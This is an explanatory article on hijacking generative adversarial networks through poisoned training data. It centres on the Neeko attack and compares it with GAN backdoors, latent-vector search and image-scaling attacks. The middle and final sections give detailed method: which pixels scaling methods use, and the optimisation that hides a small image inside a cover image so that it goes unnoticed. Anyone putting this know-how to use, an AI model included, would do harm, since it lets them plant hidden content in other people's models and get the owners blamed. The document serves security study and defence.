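# Model Hijacking of Generative Adversarial Networks Through Poisoned Training Data

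## GANs, poisoned training data and what counts as hijacking

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new images resembling those in its training set. In a model hijacking attack, someone who supplies part of the training set prepares those images so that the finished model also does a second job its owner never asked for, while still doing its original one. The attack that researchers have described under this name for GANs is Neeko, from a paper of the same name by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) for the IEEE's multimedia conference in Nantes.

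In one case, Chu and colleagues trained an image generator on 120,000 pictures of celebrities, each 256×256 pixels, after hiding a small cartoon avatar in 30% of them. At full size, the generator's images look like the faces an owner would want. When the images are shrunk to 32×32 pixels, some become cartoon avatars and the rest remain faces.

### The two networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, which pair a generator with a discriminator. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image, and different vectors give different images. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the image came from the training set rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with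 both sides improving until the fake notes pass for real ones.

Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from the latent vector z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate on an image x. Training is then a contest over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages over training images and is high when the discriminator rates them as real. The second averages over generated images and is high when the discriminator rates them as fake. Discriminator updates raise the sum, and generator updates lower it. Since the generator has no influence on the first term, it can lower the sum only by making images that the discriminator rates as real. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps on a mixed batch and one generator step. Early in training, the fakes are so obvious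 that the second term gives the generator almost nothing to learn from, so Goodfellow and colleagues have it maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of the image x among training images and generated images. With this discriminator, the GAN objective reaches its minimum of −log 4 only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the discriminator returns ½ for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks have no such guarantee and sometimes map many latent vectors to the same image, but training still draws the generator towards the distribution of the training set, whatever that set contains. The objective has no term for what the owner meant to teach. If 30% of the "real" images carry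 an avatar in their pixels, the target distribution includes such images.

Most of the hijacking experiments use StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for realistic faces. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) credits the original StyleGAN with better faces than any earlier model had produced, but also describes a defect called texture sticking, in which fine detail such as a beard stays at fixed pixel coordinates while the face around it moves. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) introduced StyleGAN v3, which redesigned the generator so that detail moves with the surface it belongs to. StyleGAN v3 is the main target in Neeko, with additional checks on StyleGAN v2 and two older, simpler designs, DCGAN and WGAN. In the published experiments, StyleGAN v3 learned the hidden task even though the attack depends on exact pixel positions and the generator was built to avoid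 tying detail to the pixel grid.

### Reading PSNR and FID

The results in this literature rest largely on two measures, one for pairs of images and one for whole sets.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an image with an altered copy, pixel by pixel. Take the difference at each pixel, square it, and average over the image to get the mean squared error (MSE). For images with the usual 256 brightness levels per colour channel,

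$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right) \text{ decibels (dB)}.$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means two images are more alike, and each extra 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. Chu and colleagues treat values above 25 dB as strong similarity, a threshold they take from earlier work on hiding images in other images. The typical error is about 14 levels out of 255 at 25 dB and about 8 at 30 dB.

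PSNR averages error over the whole image, so a high score can mask large changes to a few pixels. Downscaling an image from 256 to 32 pixels a side can keep just one pixel in every 64. If an attacker shifts only those pixels, by 100 levels each, the full-size image still scores about 26 dB. Someone who zooms in may well see speckles in an image whose PSNR is above 25 dB.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images and says nothing about any single one. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed it as a test of how well a GAN has learned its data. The recipe is to pass every image through Inception, a network already trained to recognise objects, and to keep the values from its last pooling layer in place of the pixels. Each set of images then becomes a cloud of points, which the method summarises by its mean and its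 covariance (how widely the points spread, and in which directions). With m and C for the generated images and m_w and C_w for the reference images,

$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

An FID of zero indicates that the means and covariances match, and lower scores indicate a closer match. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set, and the StyleGAN v3 paper does the same. Heusel and colleagues' best DCGAN on celebrity faces reached an FID of 12.5, and another GAN design reached 3. Their appendix shows faces from much worse DCGANs, with FIDs up to 500.

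In a test directly relevant to poisoned data, they also replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of a set of celebrity faces with pictures of other things, and FID rose at every step. So FID responds to foreign images in a set, at least at those proportions and when the images look foreign. A camouflaged image, meaning a normal-looking picture with another hidden inside it, still looks like a face at full size, so there is much less reason to expect FID to react to it.

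FID remains the standard in 2026, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives good reasons to interpret it carefully. When Lee and Kim let the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 take more steps per picture, an automatic quality score for individual pictures improved while FID against a common reference set got worse. Two-thirds of that worsening lay along one direction in the feature space that they associate with simpler compositions. A rise of a point or two in a suspect generator's FID therefore gives little indication of what has changed, and an unchanged FID is weak evidence that the generator is unchanged.

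### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

The word "poisoning" causes some confusion because it can mean either tampering with training data, a method that backdoor and hijacking attacks can also use, or the goal of damaging a model. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021), which introduced the idea of hijacking, describes ordinary poisoning as an attempt to make a model worse at its job, for instance by adding wrongly labelled examples.

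A backdoor leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears in the input. The usual example is a white square in the corner of a photograph, which makes the model give the picture a label that the attacker chose. Hijacking adds a whole second task while keeping the first. Salem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a narrow case of hijacking, in which the hidden task is only to attach one label to any input with the trigger.

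Backdoors and hijacking are easier to tell apart in GANs, because a generator's only input is usually a random vector. Researchers have built backdoors into GANs, but according to Chu and colleagues those attacks typically need full access to the model and a change to its loss function (the quantity that training minimises). A hijacked GAN needs no special vector. It produces camouflaged images from ordinary random vectors, and shrinking those images after generation reveals the hidden ones, so an auditor who looks only for suspicious inputs would miss the attack.

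Some attacks fit none of these descriptions. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that alters training data to change how often two particular features occur together in a generator's output. The generator still works, has no trigger and has gained no new task.

Chu and colleagues count an attack as a successful hijacking only if the hidden task works acceptably, the original task stays usable, and the poison goes unnoticed. For classifiers, Salem and colleagues also required that the model do no better than chance on pictures from the hidden task that the attacker hasn't camouflaged. Their hijacked models met it, with about 10% accuracy in classifying the ten digits. The requirement has no obvious counterpart for a GAN like StyleGAN, because users don't give it pictures as input.

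"Unnoticed" is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. A high PSNR is evidence that camouflaged images resemble the originals, but it does not show whether a person or program looking for them would detect them.

### From hidden labels to hidden pictures

Salem and colleagues presented their attack on image classifiers at the NDSS security symposium in 2022. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits. The attacker first pairs each object label with a digit, so "airplane" might stand for 0 and "automobile" for 1. The pairing can be arbitrary, but it has to stay the same throughout.

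The digits themselves would stand out in a collection of photographs, so the attacker disguises them with a network called the Camouflager. It has two encoders, one that takes in a digit and one that takes in a photograph, and a decoder that merges the two codes into a single picture. Two losses shape the result:

- The visual loss is the pixel difference between the output and the photograph, so the output comes to look like the photograph.
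- The semantic loss is the difference between the output and the digit in the features that an off-the-shelf recognition network extracts from each. It makes the output resemble the digit to a neural network, though not to a person.

The attacker gives each disguised digit its paired label and adds the digits to the training set. Once the classifier is trained, the attacker disguises a new digit in the same way and submits it. The classifier returns "airplane", which the attacker translates back to 0.

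This worked very well when the hidden task was reading digits. A hijacked classifier of everyday objects read 99% of the digits correctly and lost half a percentage point of accuracy on its original task. Harder hidden tasks were less accurate even with an extra loss term, reaching 58.6% on a ten-way object task and 73.7% on a face-attribute task. Because the method paired labels between the two tasks, the hidden task could not have more classes than the original. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later set out to handle this mismatch, and *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) tried to reduce the number of poisoned samples.

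Si, Backes and colleagues (2023), in *Two-in-One*, extended the attack to models that write text, such as translators and summarisers. Their hidden task was still classification, for example deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, but a translator outputs a sentence and the attacker needs a label. They therefore encoded the label in stopwords, the very common words found in any text. They split a list of 232 German stopwords in half, assigning 116 to "positive" and 116 to "negative". They then had a language model edit ordinary translations by swapping in or inserting stopwords from the half matching the label, while keeping the meaning close. A translator trained on these examples uses more stopwords from one half or the other in its output, and the attacker counts them to get the label. This recovered the right label 84.63% of the time on one hidden task and 93.30% on another.

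So by 2023 attackers had already used a generative model as host, but only to obtain labels. A label contains so little information that almost any consistent difference in the output can encode it, and the attacker uses a private table to translate that difference into a label.

This shortcut is not available when the hidden task is to generate pictures. Chu and colleagues argue that the 2022 Camouflager fails here because it stores the hidden image as features, which a person cannot see. A GAN trained on its output would at best produce faces with digit-like features, which would be extremely difficult to turn back into a readable digit. They instead hide actual pixels, arranged so that shrinking the picture keeps them and discards most of the rest.

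The first half of this argument seems right, because if the product is to be a picture, someone must be able to see it. The second half is weaker. Chu and colleagues tested the old Camouflager's architecture, but with new losses that work on pixels, so the experiment does not show how well the original losses would have worked. One version of their own attack also replaces plain shrinking with a small trained decoder. If an attacker may use a decoder, then only the decoder's output has to be recognisable to the eye, and the distinction between hiding pixels and hiding features is less sharp than the argument suggests.

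### Whether Neeko was the first

The full version of the paper calls Neeko "the first and the only model hijacking attack against GANs". The conference abstract of *Neeko* (2025) more carefully says "tailored for" GANs, but it also describes extending hijacking from classifiers to generative models, without accounting for the translation and summarisation models hijacked in 2023.

*Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Tian and colleagues, SecureComm 2019) is an older but better test of the claim. It describes an attack on a network that removes raindrops from a car's camera images. The network learns from pairs of pictures, one with raindrops and one without. In 6.25% of the pairs, Ding and colleagues pasted five traffic lights into each picture, red in the rainy version and green at the same spots in the clean one. The trained network removed raindrops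 and also turned red lights green. Rain removal hardly suffered, as PSNR against the clean pictures fell by only 0.66%. A second attack changed a speed limit from 30 to 80 km/h, and a third changed the light only if a particular cartoon pattern appeared with it.

This looks a lot like hijacking under the three conditions. The extra task works, and the original one still works too. Ding and colleagues also tried to make the change hard to notice by placing the pasted objects where viewers were unlikely to look. They did all of this through the training data alone. The raindrop remover is also a GAN in the broad sense, because it trains against a discriminator. The full Neeko paper does not cite their work.

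However, the raindrop remover is a conditional model that transforms an existing picture, while StyleGAN generates one from random numbers. Its hidden task needs a red light in the input, and one could reasonably call that light a trigger, even in the version without the cartoon pattern. The poison is also visible to anyone who looks at the right corner of the picture. Finally, the task is a local edit, and the network never learns to produce pictures from a second dataset.

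On balance the broad claim, first hijacking of any GAN, is doubtful, and it depends on how strictly one defines both "hijacking" and "GAN". A narrower claim holds up against this precedent: Neeko makes a GAN that starts from random vectors learn a second, unrelated kind of image through poisoned data alone. (Ding and colleagues have a priority claim of their own, to be the first to consider security risks in the training of deep generative models.)

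Neeko's main contribution is the kind of output it hides. The hijacked generator produces new avatars or digits in the style of a dataset that its owner never chose, and a person can recognise them once the image is shrunk. Hiding one image inside another was already a known way to deceive systems that shrink images before processing them. Chu and colleagues used the technique to train a generator, and they built a neural network, the Disguiser, to prepare the poisoned images much faster than the older method.

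## What an attacker must control and what the attack would gain

In the threat model that Chu and colleagues use, the attacker can add images to a GAN's training set and has no other influence on the model. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture, can't change its loss function and never sees its weights. The demands fall on the data instead, and on the form in which the finished generator's images reach the attacker. An owner can check them with four questions:

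- Could one outside party have supplied around 30% of the training images, under one name or several?
- Could that party get tens of thousands of images resembling the rest of the set, to use as cover images?
- Do supplied images go into training with their pixels unchanged?
- Can outsiders get the generator's images at full size, again with their pixels unchanged?

The last two questions matter because the basic attack is fragile. Chu and colleagues found that shifting the pixels slightly could stop a camouflaged image from turning into the hidden one, and mirroring had the same effect in the examples they show. Their robustness tests did not cover lossy compression such as JPEG, which also alters pixel values. The decoder version of the attack still worked after both shifting and mirroring, but only someone who has the decoder can see the hidden images.

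The attacker also needs to know whether and how the owner will resize the training images. In the main experiments, the camouflaged images already had the resolution at which the GAN trained, 128 or 256 pixels a side. If the owner resized them, the hidden pixels would probably be scrambled unless the attacker had planned for that exact step.

Face generators often come with such a step. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) prepared the face photographs for *Image2StyleGAN* with StyleGAN's own code, which moves each face into a standard position. Moving or rotating a photograph generally recalculates its pixels, which would probably destroy an image hidden in a raw photo. The risk is greater for an owner who accepts already aligned faces and skips the step.

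### Supplying 30% of a training set

A 30% share of camouflaged images meant 36,000 of 120,000 images for the celebrity faces and the chest X-rays, and 21,000 of 70,000 for FFHQ, a set of high-quality face photographs. To reach that share, an attacker adding to a clean set needs about 43 camouflaged images for every 100 clean ones. Smaller shares can work when the training set is large, but Chu and colleagues list the high rate as a limitation of the attack.

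For a dataset scraped from many websites, 21,000 images is a lot for one party to plant. The attacker would have to publish that many convincing photographs on sites the scraper visits, and the images would have to be collected without being resized or recompressed. Planting them this way is conceivable if the scrape relies on a few large sites. Chu and colleagues did not test this, since they put the camouflaged images straight into the training set.

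A large contracted supplier is in a much better position. A firm that delivers a third of the images, in the size and format the owner requested, meets the first three conditions through its normal work and already has genuine images to use as covers. But the firm would be easy to identify afterwards, because the files it delivered still contain the hidden images. Given that risk, a deliberate attack by the firm seems less likely than one by a dishonest employee or an intruder who alters the files before delivery.

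Medical imaging deserves particular attention because one institution can supply an entire dataset. The more than 100,000 chest X-rays in the Neeko experiments all came from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. Jin and Li (2022) explain in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* that synthetic scans are in demand because privacy rules make real ones hard to share and diagnostic models need more examples than most hospitals have. They cite GANs that generated images of lung cancer in 2020 and of abnormal cervical cells in 2021, both to help train other models.

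Those examples are now five or six years old. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, is evidence that GANs remain a research topic, but it does not establish how many hospitals or companies still train them on other parties' images, so the number of projects exposed to this attack is unclear. Small datasets make it easier for an attacker to supply a large share of the images, since 30% of 2,000 scans is only 600. But they can also limit the attack, because the quality of the hidden task depends more on the number of camouflaged images than on their share.

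### Federated training

In federated training, several parties train one model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group might train a copy on its own scans and send the copy's parameters to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. The server never receives the scans, so it can't inspect them for hidden images.

Jin and Li studied a malicious participant with nearly the same powers as Neeko's attacker. The participant followed the training procedure and tampered only with its own images, adding a small patch that covered 0.5% to 6.25% of each image. The shared generator then produced noisy images with little medical value. Jin and Li attribute this to the malicious participant's discriminator, which overfitted to the poisoned images and disrupted the balance between it and the local generator. Averaging then spread the damage to the other participants.

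*Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reported that the malicious discriminator's loss approached zero almost from the start, while the losses of honest participants kept fluctuating. The proposed defence, FedDetect, uses such differences. The server looks for participants whose training losses are outliers, keeps a record over many rounds, and gives those it flags repeatedly less weight in the average.

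This attack ruins the generator, whereas a hijacker needs it to keep working well. Camouflaged images might disrupt training less than visible patches do, but Chu and colleagues trained each GAN on one pooled dataset, so their results don't settle the question. Averaging should also dilute a single attacker's influence. If ten hospitals hold equal numbers of images, one hospital can camouflage at most 10% of the total, and three would have to collude to reach 30%.

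### Getting the owner blamed

Chu and colleagues give two main reasons for carrying out this attack. One is that the model's owner may be held accountable for what the hijacked model produces. For example, if an attacker hijacks a company's face generator so that it also produces pornography, the company may be accused of running an illegal or unethical service.

A difficulty for the attacker is that the company's customers see faces unless someone shrinks the images to 32×32 pixels by the right method, and few customers would have a reason to do that. A website might make tiny thumbnails, or another program might shrink images before processing them, but either would match the attacker's chosen size and method only by luck.

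The attacker is the person most likely to shrink the images, and could publish instructions for doing so along with the accusation. Anyone could then download a batch of the company's images, shrink them and find hidden pictures in roughly the proportion that the attacker had planted, which would embarrass the company. The more robust version of the attack would be less convincing to demonstrate, because the attacker would also have to hand out the decoder, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the decoder was inventing the pictures.

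The attack might harm a model's owner even if nobody sees the hidden images. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) consider companies that unknowingly use a backdoored generator. They expect that a compliance officer who learned that the generator could produce offensive or illegal images would shut it down immediately, even if it had never produced any. If the company had used generated images to train other models, it might have to prove that no such images were in the training data or scrap those models. This is a prediction, not a record of what companies have done, but it seems reasonable. The owner of a hijacked GAN would be in a worse position, since a large part of the model's ordinary output contains the hidden images.

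The hidden pictures are about the size of a desktop icon. Chu and colleagues hid cartoon avatars, anime faces and handwritten digits, so their experiments don't show whether illicit material would be recognisable enough at that size to support a legal complaint. An owner who has kept the suppliers' files also has a decent defence, because shrinking those files would reveal where the pictures came from. Getting the owner held accountable is a believable motive for someone who wants to embarrass a particular company, but for anyone else the attack is a lot of work for an uncertain result.

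### Free computing

The other motive is what Chu and colleagues call parasitic computing, in which the attacker uses the generator for a private task while the owner pays to train and run it. They give the cost of training StyleGAN v3 as about $2,391, a figure from the cloud provider Lambda, and that of hosting a GAN on Google Cloud in Europe as at least $1.375 an hour, or roughly $1,000 a month.

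The $2,391 that Chu and colleagues quote is the cost of training a generator of 1024×1024 images. The attacker gets 32×32 images, which have 1/1,024 as many pixels, so the attack saves the cost of training a 32×32 generator. If cost were proportional to the number of pixels, that would be $2.33. The actual cost is probably higher, because a small generator still needs many training steps and has fixed overheads, but it is likely to be a small fraction of $2,391.

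The attacker must also collect tens of thousands of small images to hide, find as many cover images, and prepare the camouflaged versions, which takes hours of computing even with the Disguiser. Anyone who has the small images could instead train a small generator on them. They would then not have to sort through the hijacked generator's output, most of which contains no hidden image when the poisoning rate is 30%.

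Free hosting is no more persuasive as a motive for the attack. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, note that web services built on GANs often run the generator on the user's own device to reduce the server's load. A generator of 32×32 images should be small enough to run this way, and its owner would then pay almost nothing to run it.

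Chu and colleagues also mention a related motive, avoiding regulation, which makes somewhat more sense. Someone who must not be seen training a generator on banned images might value the disguise more than the money. But they would still have to possess the banned images, pass them to the owner in camouflaged form, and accept icon-sized images as output.

### Supplying a corrupted model

Some other ways of making a generator produce unexpected images need no access to the training data. Rawat and colleagues looked at companies that download a trained generator because they can't afford to train one. They quote a training time of more than 41 days for StyleGAN on 1024×1024 faces, using a single V100, a data-centre GPU. In their scenario, the attacker alters a clean model and offers the altered copy for download.

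They demonstrated this by making StyleGAN produce a stop sign. First they searched for internal values that made the existing network draw the sign. Then they replaced one layer with a larger one and trained it to output those values for one secret latent vector, while treating all other vectors as before. This took less than a day on one V100 and made the model about 18% larger. Pixel values in ordinary images changed by just over 2% on average.

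The same general approach can add a second kind of image to a generator's output. In a smaller experiment, Rawat and colleagues retrained a generator of handwritten digits to produce pictures of clothing when given vectors from a reserved region. These pictures appear at the generator's full size.

The weakness of this approach is that the attacker must control or predict the latent vector that triggers the stop sign on the victim's computer, for instance by knowing the random number generator's seed. Rawat and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish example code with a fixed seed alongside the model and hope that the victim copies it.

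Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, assume an attacker with still more access, who runs the training. The generator is trained against two discriminators, one trained on the owner's images and the other on the attacker's. The second receives only those generated images made from marked vectors, in which the attacker has set the last number to −100. The generator's loss weights the two discriminators equally. FID on the original task changed by about 2% or less. However, the attacker's images in these tests were a subset of the owner's, such as the digits 0 to 4 out of all ten, so the tests are weaker evidence that the method can teach a GAN to make kinds of images absent from the owner's data.

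### Searching a clean generator

It is also possible to get foreign images out of a generator that nobody has tampered with. Pasquini and colleagues choose a target picture x and look for a latent vector z that makes the generator G reproduce it:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; d\big(x, G(z)\big) + \rho(z)$$

Here d measures the difference between the target and the generated image. The penalty ρ keeps the vector's mean, spread and similar statistics close to those of a random vector, so that an owner who screens inputs won't reject it. The search starts from a random vector and follows the gradient, so the attacker needs the generator's weights.

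They tried this on DCGANs trained on small photographs of everyday objects, with targets from five other datasets, and got recognisable copies. The copies improved with longer latent vectors, and their average squared error fell by about two-thirds when the vector grew from 100 numbers to 512. All the vectors in that comparison passed the statistical tests. They have in mind an attacker who makes a public web service display pornographic or offensive pictures, which is very close to the accountability motive for Neeko.

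Similarly, Abdal and colleagues found that a StyleGAN model trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, dogs, paintings and cars, though less accurately than faces. StyleGAN normally converts a latent vector into one list of 512 numbers and feeds it to all 18 of its layers. This was not enough to reproduce the other images, so Abdal and colleagues gave each layer its own list. Supplying separate lists requires access to the inside of the model, which a web service that accepts only a latent vector would not give.

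Both methods copy a picture that the attacker already has. When Abdal and colleagues blended pairs of non-face pictures by interpolating between their internal values, the results were poor, and blends of different kinds of object showed the outlines of human faces. So being able to reproduce one car does not necessarily let the attacker generate new cars.

Two other attacks are less relevant than they may appear. *Hijack-GAN* (Wang, Yu and Fritz, 2020) steers a generator without seeing its weights. It trains a second network to predict attributes such as age or smiling from the latent vector, then uses that network's gradients to decide how to change the vector. Despite its name, the attack does not poison training data, and the output is still a face. Chu and colleagues compare Neeko with *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017), which alters a picture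 before a network compresses it, so that the receiver reconstructs a different picture. This attack assumes that the model can already produce the kind of image the attacker wants. Pasquini and colleagues' search is a closer comparison, but the full Neeko paper does not cite it.

| Route | Access before or during training | Access afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neeko, Chu and colleagues | About 30% of the training images | Full-size images with pixels intact | New images of a second kind, with 1/64 of the pixels |
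| Altered pre-trained model, Rawat and colleagues | None to the data, but the attacker needs a trained model's weights and a victim who adopts the altered copy | Control or prediction of the latent vector | A chosen image or a second kind, at full size |
| *BAAAN*, Salem and colleagues | Control of training | Control of the latent vector | Images from a chosen set, at full size |
| Latent search, Pasquini and colleagues | None | Weights and control of the latent vector | Copies of pictures the attacker already has |
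| Search inside StyleGAN, Abdal and colleagues | None | Weights and control of each layer's input | Copies of pictures the attacker already has |
| Attribute steering, Wang and colleagues | None | Control of the latent vector | Variations on the original kind of image |

Poisoning lets an attacker generate new foreign images from ordinary random vectors, without access to the weights. This matters most when the owner keeps the generator private and offers it only as a service, because an outsider can't alter the model or search it by gradient. If the weights are public, anyone who only wants to embarrass the owner can run a latent search on the clean model at full size, without supplying any training images.

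## How a small image is hidden inside a larger one

Neeko relies on an image-scaling attack, which exploits shrinking methods that use only a small share of a picture's pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls what the small version shows.

The preprint *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described an early form of the attack, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated it in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In their main example, a 672×224-pixel picture shows a sheep. The image classifier they attacked accepts only 224×224 pixels, so its software shrinks the picture first. The shrunken version shows a wolf, and the classifier labels it "White Wolf". Baidu's commercial recognition service labelled a similar picture "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence.

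In these attacks the victim shrinks the image, so the attacker has to match the victim's scaling method and target size. Xiao and colleagues used about 150 test images to work out the settings of cloud services. Each image contained four small animal pictures, and each animal would appear only under one combination of size and method, so the service's answer revealed its settings. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the technique to training data that the owner shrinks before use, so that the model learns from the content that shrinking reveals.

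In Chu and colleagues' attack, the attacker shrinks the image and so chooses the shrinking method instead of having to guess it. But the generator has to learn the altered pixels and reproduce them in the right places, which the older attacks did not require.

### Which pixels a scaling method uses

In the celebrity-face experiment, a 256×256 cover image shrinks to 32×32. The scaling factor is 8, so each pixel of the small image corresponds to a block of 8×8 pixels in the large one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block. It uses 1,024 of the 65,536 pixels, and the other 98.4% have no effect on the result.

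Other methods blend several pixels. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the closest pixels, normally two in each direction. Bicubic scaling does the same with four in each direction and more complex weights. Area averaging weights every pixel in the block equally.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two quantities, the scaling factor β and the width σ of the window of pixels that the method blends. To shrink a row of pixels, the method slides this window along the row in steps of β. If the step is longer than the window, the window jumps over some pixels, and those pixels drop out of the calculation. For square images, the share r of pixels that count is at most

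$$r \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

At a scaling factor of 8 this gives:

| Method | Window width in pixels | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 1/4 |
| Area averaging | 8 | All |

The attack relies on aliasing. If a program samples a finely detailed pattern too sparsely, the samples fit a different, coarser pattern equally well. This is why wheels can appear to turn backwards on film. Ordinary image processing tries to suppress such artefacts, but *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes how an attacker arranges the image to maximise them.

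Software libraries implement the same scaling method differently, so a method's name does not reliably show which pixels it uses. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear window at two pixels however much the image shrank. Pillow widened it in proportion to the scaling factor, to 16 pixels at a factor of 8, so neighbouring windows overlapped and every part of the image contributed. *A Robust Image Steganographic Scheme against General Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes the same difference between standard and "anti-aliasing" versions. When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width, standard bilinear scaling blends 2×2 pixels and the anti-aliasing version blends 8×8. Pillow did not widen the window for nearest-neighbour scaling, which is as easy to attack in Pillow as in other libraries.

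The exact position of the window also matters. Bilinear weights fall to zero one pixel away from the centre, so a window centred exactly on a pixel uses only that pixel. TensorFlow placed the centre for output pixel p at pβ, which is a whole number whenever β is. At a factor of 8, its bilinear scaling was equivalent to nearest-neighbour scaling. OpenCV used (p + 0.5)β − 0.5, which at a factor of 8 gives 3.5, 11.5 and so on, halfway between two pixels, so it blended them. At a factor of 7 or 9, its windows would also have been centred on single pixels.

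Pixel position matters when looking for hidden images, because two programs can use different pixels for a scaling method with the same name. By the formulas Quiring and colleagues list, nearest-neighbour scaling at a factor of 8 used columns 0, 8, 16 and so on in TensorFlow, but columns 4, 12, 20 and so on in Pillow. A picture hidden for one would not have appeared in the other. These formulas describe versions from 2019, and current versions may behave differently.

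### The smallest change that works

Call the cover image S, the hidden image T and the change to the cover image Δ. Xiao and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues after them, look for the smallest change that makes the shrunken result match the hidden image:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack minimises the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. No pixel of the shrunken image may differ from the hidden image by more than ε, and every pixel of the camouflaged image must stay between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set ε at 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels. Quiring and colleagues started at 1 and raised it as far as 50 when no solution existed, since a single row or column without a solution could otherwise make the whole attack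 fail.

Each pixel of a shrunken image is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, so the constraints are linear. A squared objective with linear constraints is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem for which reliable solvers exist. It would be a large one for a whole image, but the common libraries shrink the width first and then the height, which allows the attacker to split it up. One matrix multiplication describes each step:

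$$\text{scale}(X) = L \, X \, R$$

Here R shrinks the width and L the height, and both depend only on the scaling method and the image sizes. To hide T in a 256×256 cover, the attacker works backwards, first finding an image 32 pixels wide and 256 high that becomes T when its height shrinks. This means solving for each of the 32 columns separately. The attacker then finds a full-size image that becomes this intermediate one when its width shrinks, solving for each of the 256 rows. For colour images, the attacker does all of this separately for each of the three colour channels.

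Most of this is unnecessary with nearest-neighbour scaling, because each constraint involves a single pixel of the cover image and no pixel appears in two constraints. The best solution is to move each of these 1,024 pixels to within ε of its counterpart in the hidden image and leave the rest unchanged.

With area averaging, the attacker has to make the average of each 64-pixel block match the corresponding hidden pixel. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, shifts every pixel in the block by the full difference between the block's original average and the hidden pixel. The result looks like an enlarged copy of the hidden image with only the cover's fine texture left, so anyone viewing the picture at full size would see the hidden image.

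Bilinear scaling lies in between. When the window falls halfway between pixels in both directions, as it did in OpenCV at a factor of 8, four pixels share the weight equally and each has to change by the full difference. The total squared change is then four times what nearest-neighbour scaling needs.

### Why the change is hard to see

Suppose the attacker alters only the pixels that nearest-neighbour scaling uses, by a root-mean-square amount d. The mean squared error over the whole image is then d²/64, and

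$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2 \times 64}{d^2}\right) = 20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{2040}{d}\right) \text{ dB}.$$

A change of d = 64, a quarter of the full brightness range, gives a score of about 30 dB. The score falls to 25 dB, the threshold that Chu and colleagues use for strong similarity, only when d reaches 115.

Changes larger than that are uncommon even between unrelated pictures. If the cover pixels and the hidden pixels were independent and spread evenly over the 256 levels, d would be about 104 and the PSNR nearly 26 dB. Even changing every overwritten pixel from black to white would give a PSNR of 18 dB. A PSNR above 25 dB therefore results mostly from the scaling factor of 8 and is weak evidence that the attacker hid the picture skilfully.

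The scaling factor makes a large difference because the share of altered pixels is inversely proportional to its square. Halving the factor from 8 to 4 would subtract 6 dB, bringing the random pair down to about 20 dB. Doubling it to 16 would add 6 dB but shrink the hidden image to 16×16 pixels. Chu and colleagues chose 8 because earlier work on image-scaling attacks recommended it.

The scaling method matters in the same way. For the same random pair at a factor of 8, the halfway bilinear case would lower the PSNR by 6 dB compared with nearest-neighbour scaling, and area averaging would lower it by 18 dB, to about 8 dB. Quiring and colleagues tried to attack area averaging directly and got an average PSNR of 8.6 dB, close to this estimate, and the hidden picture was visible in every image.

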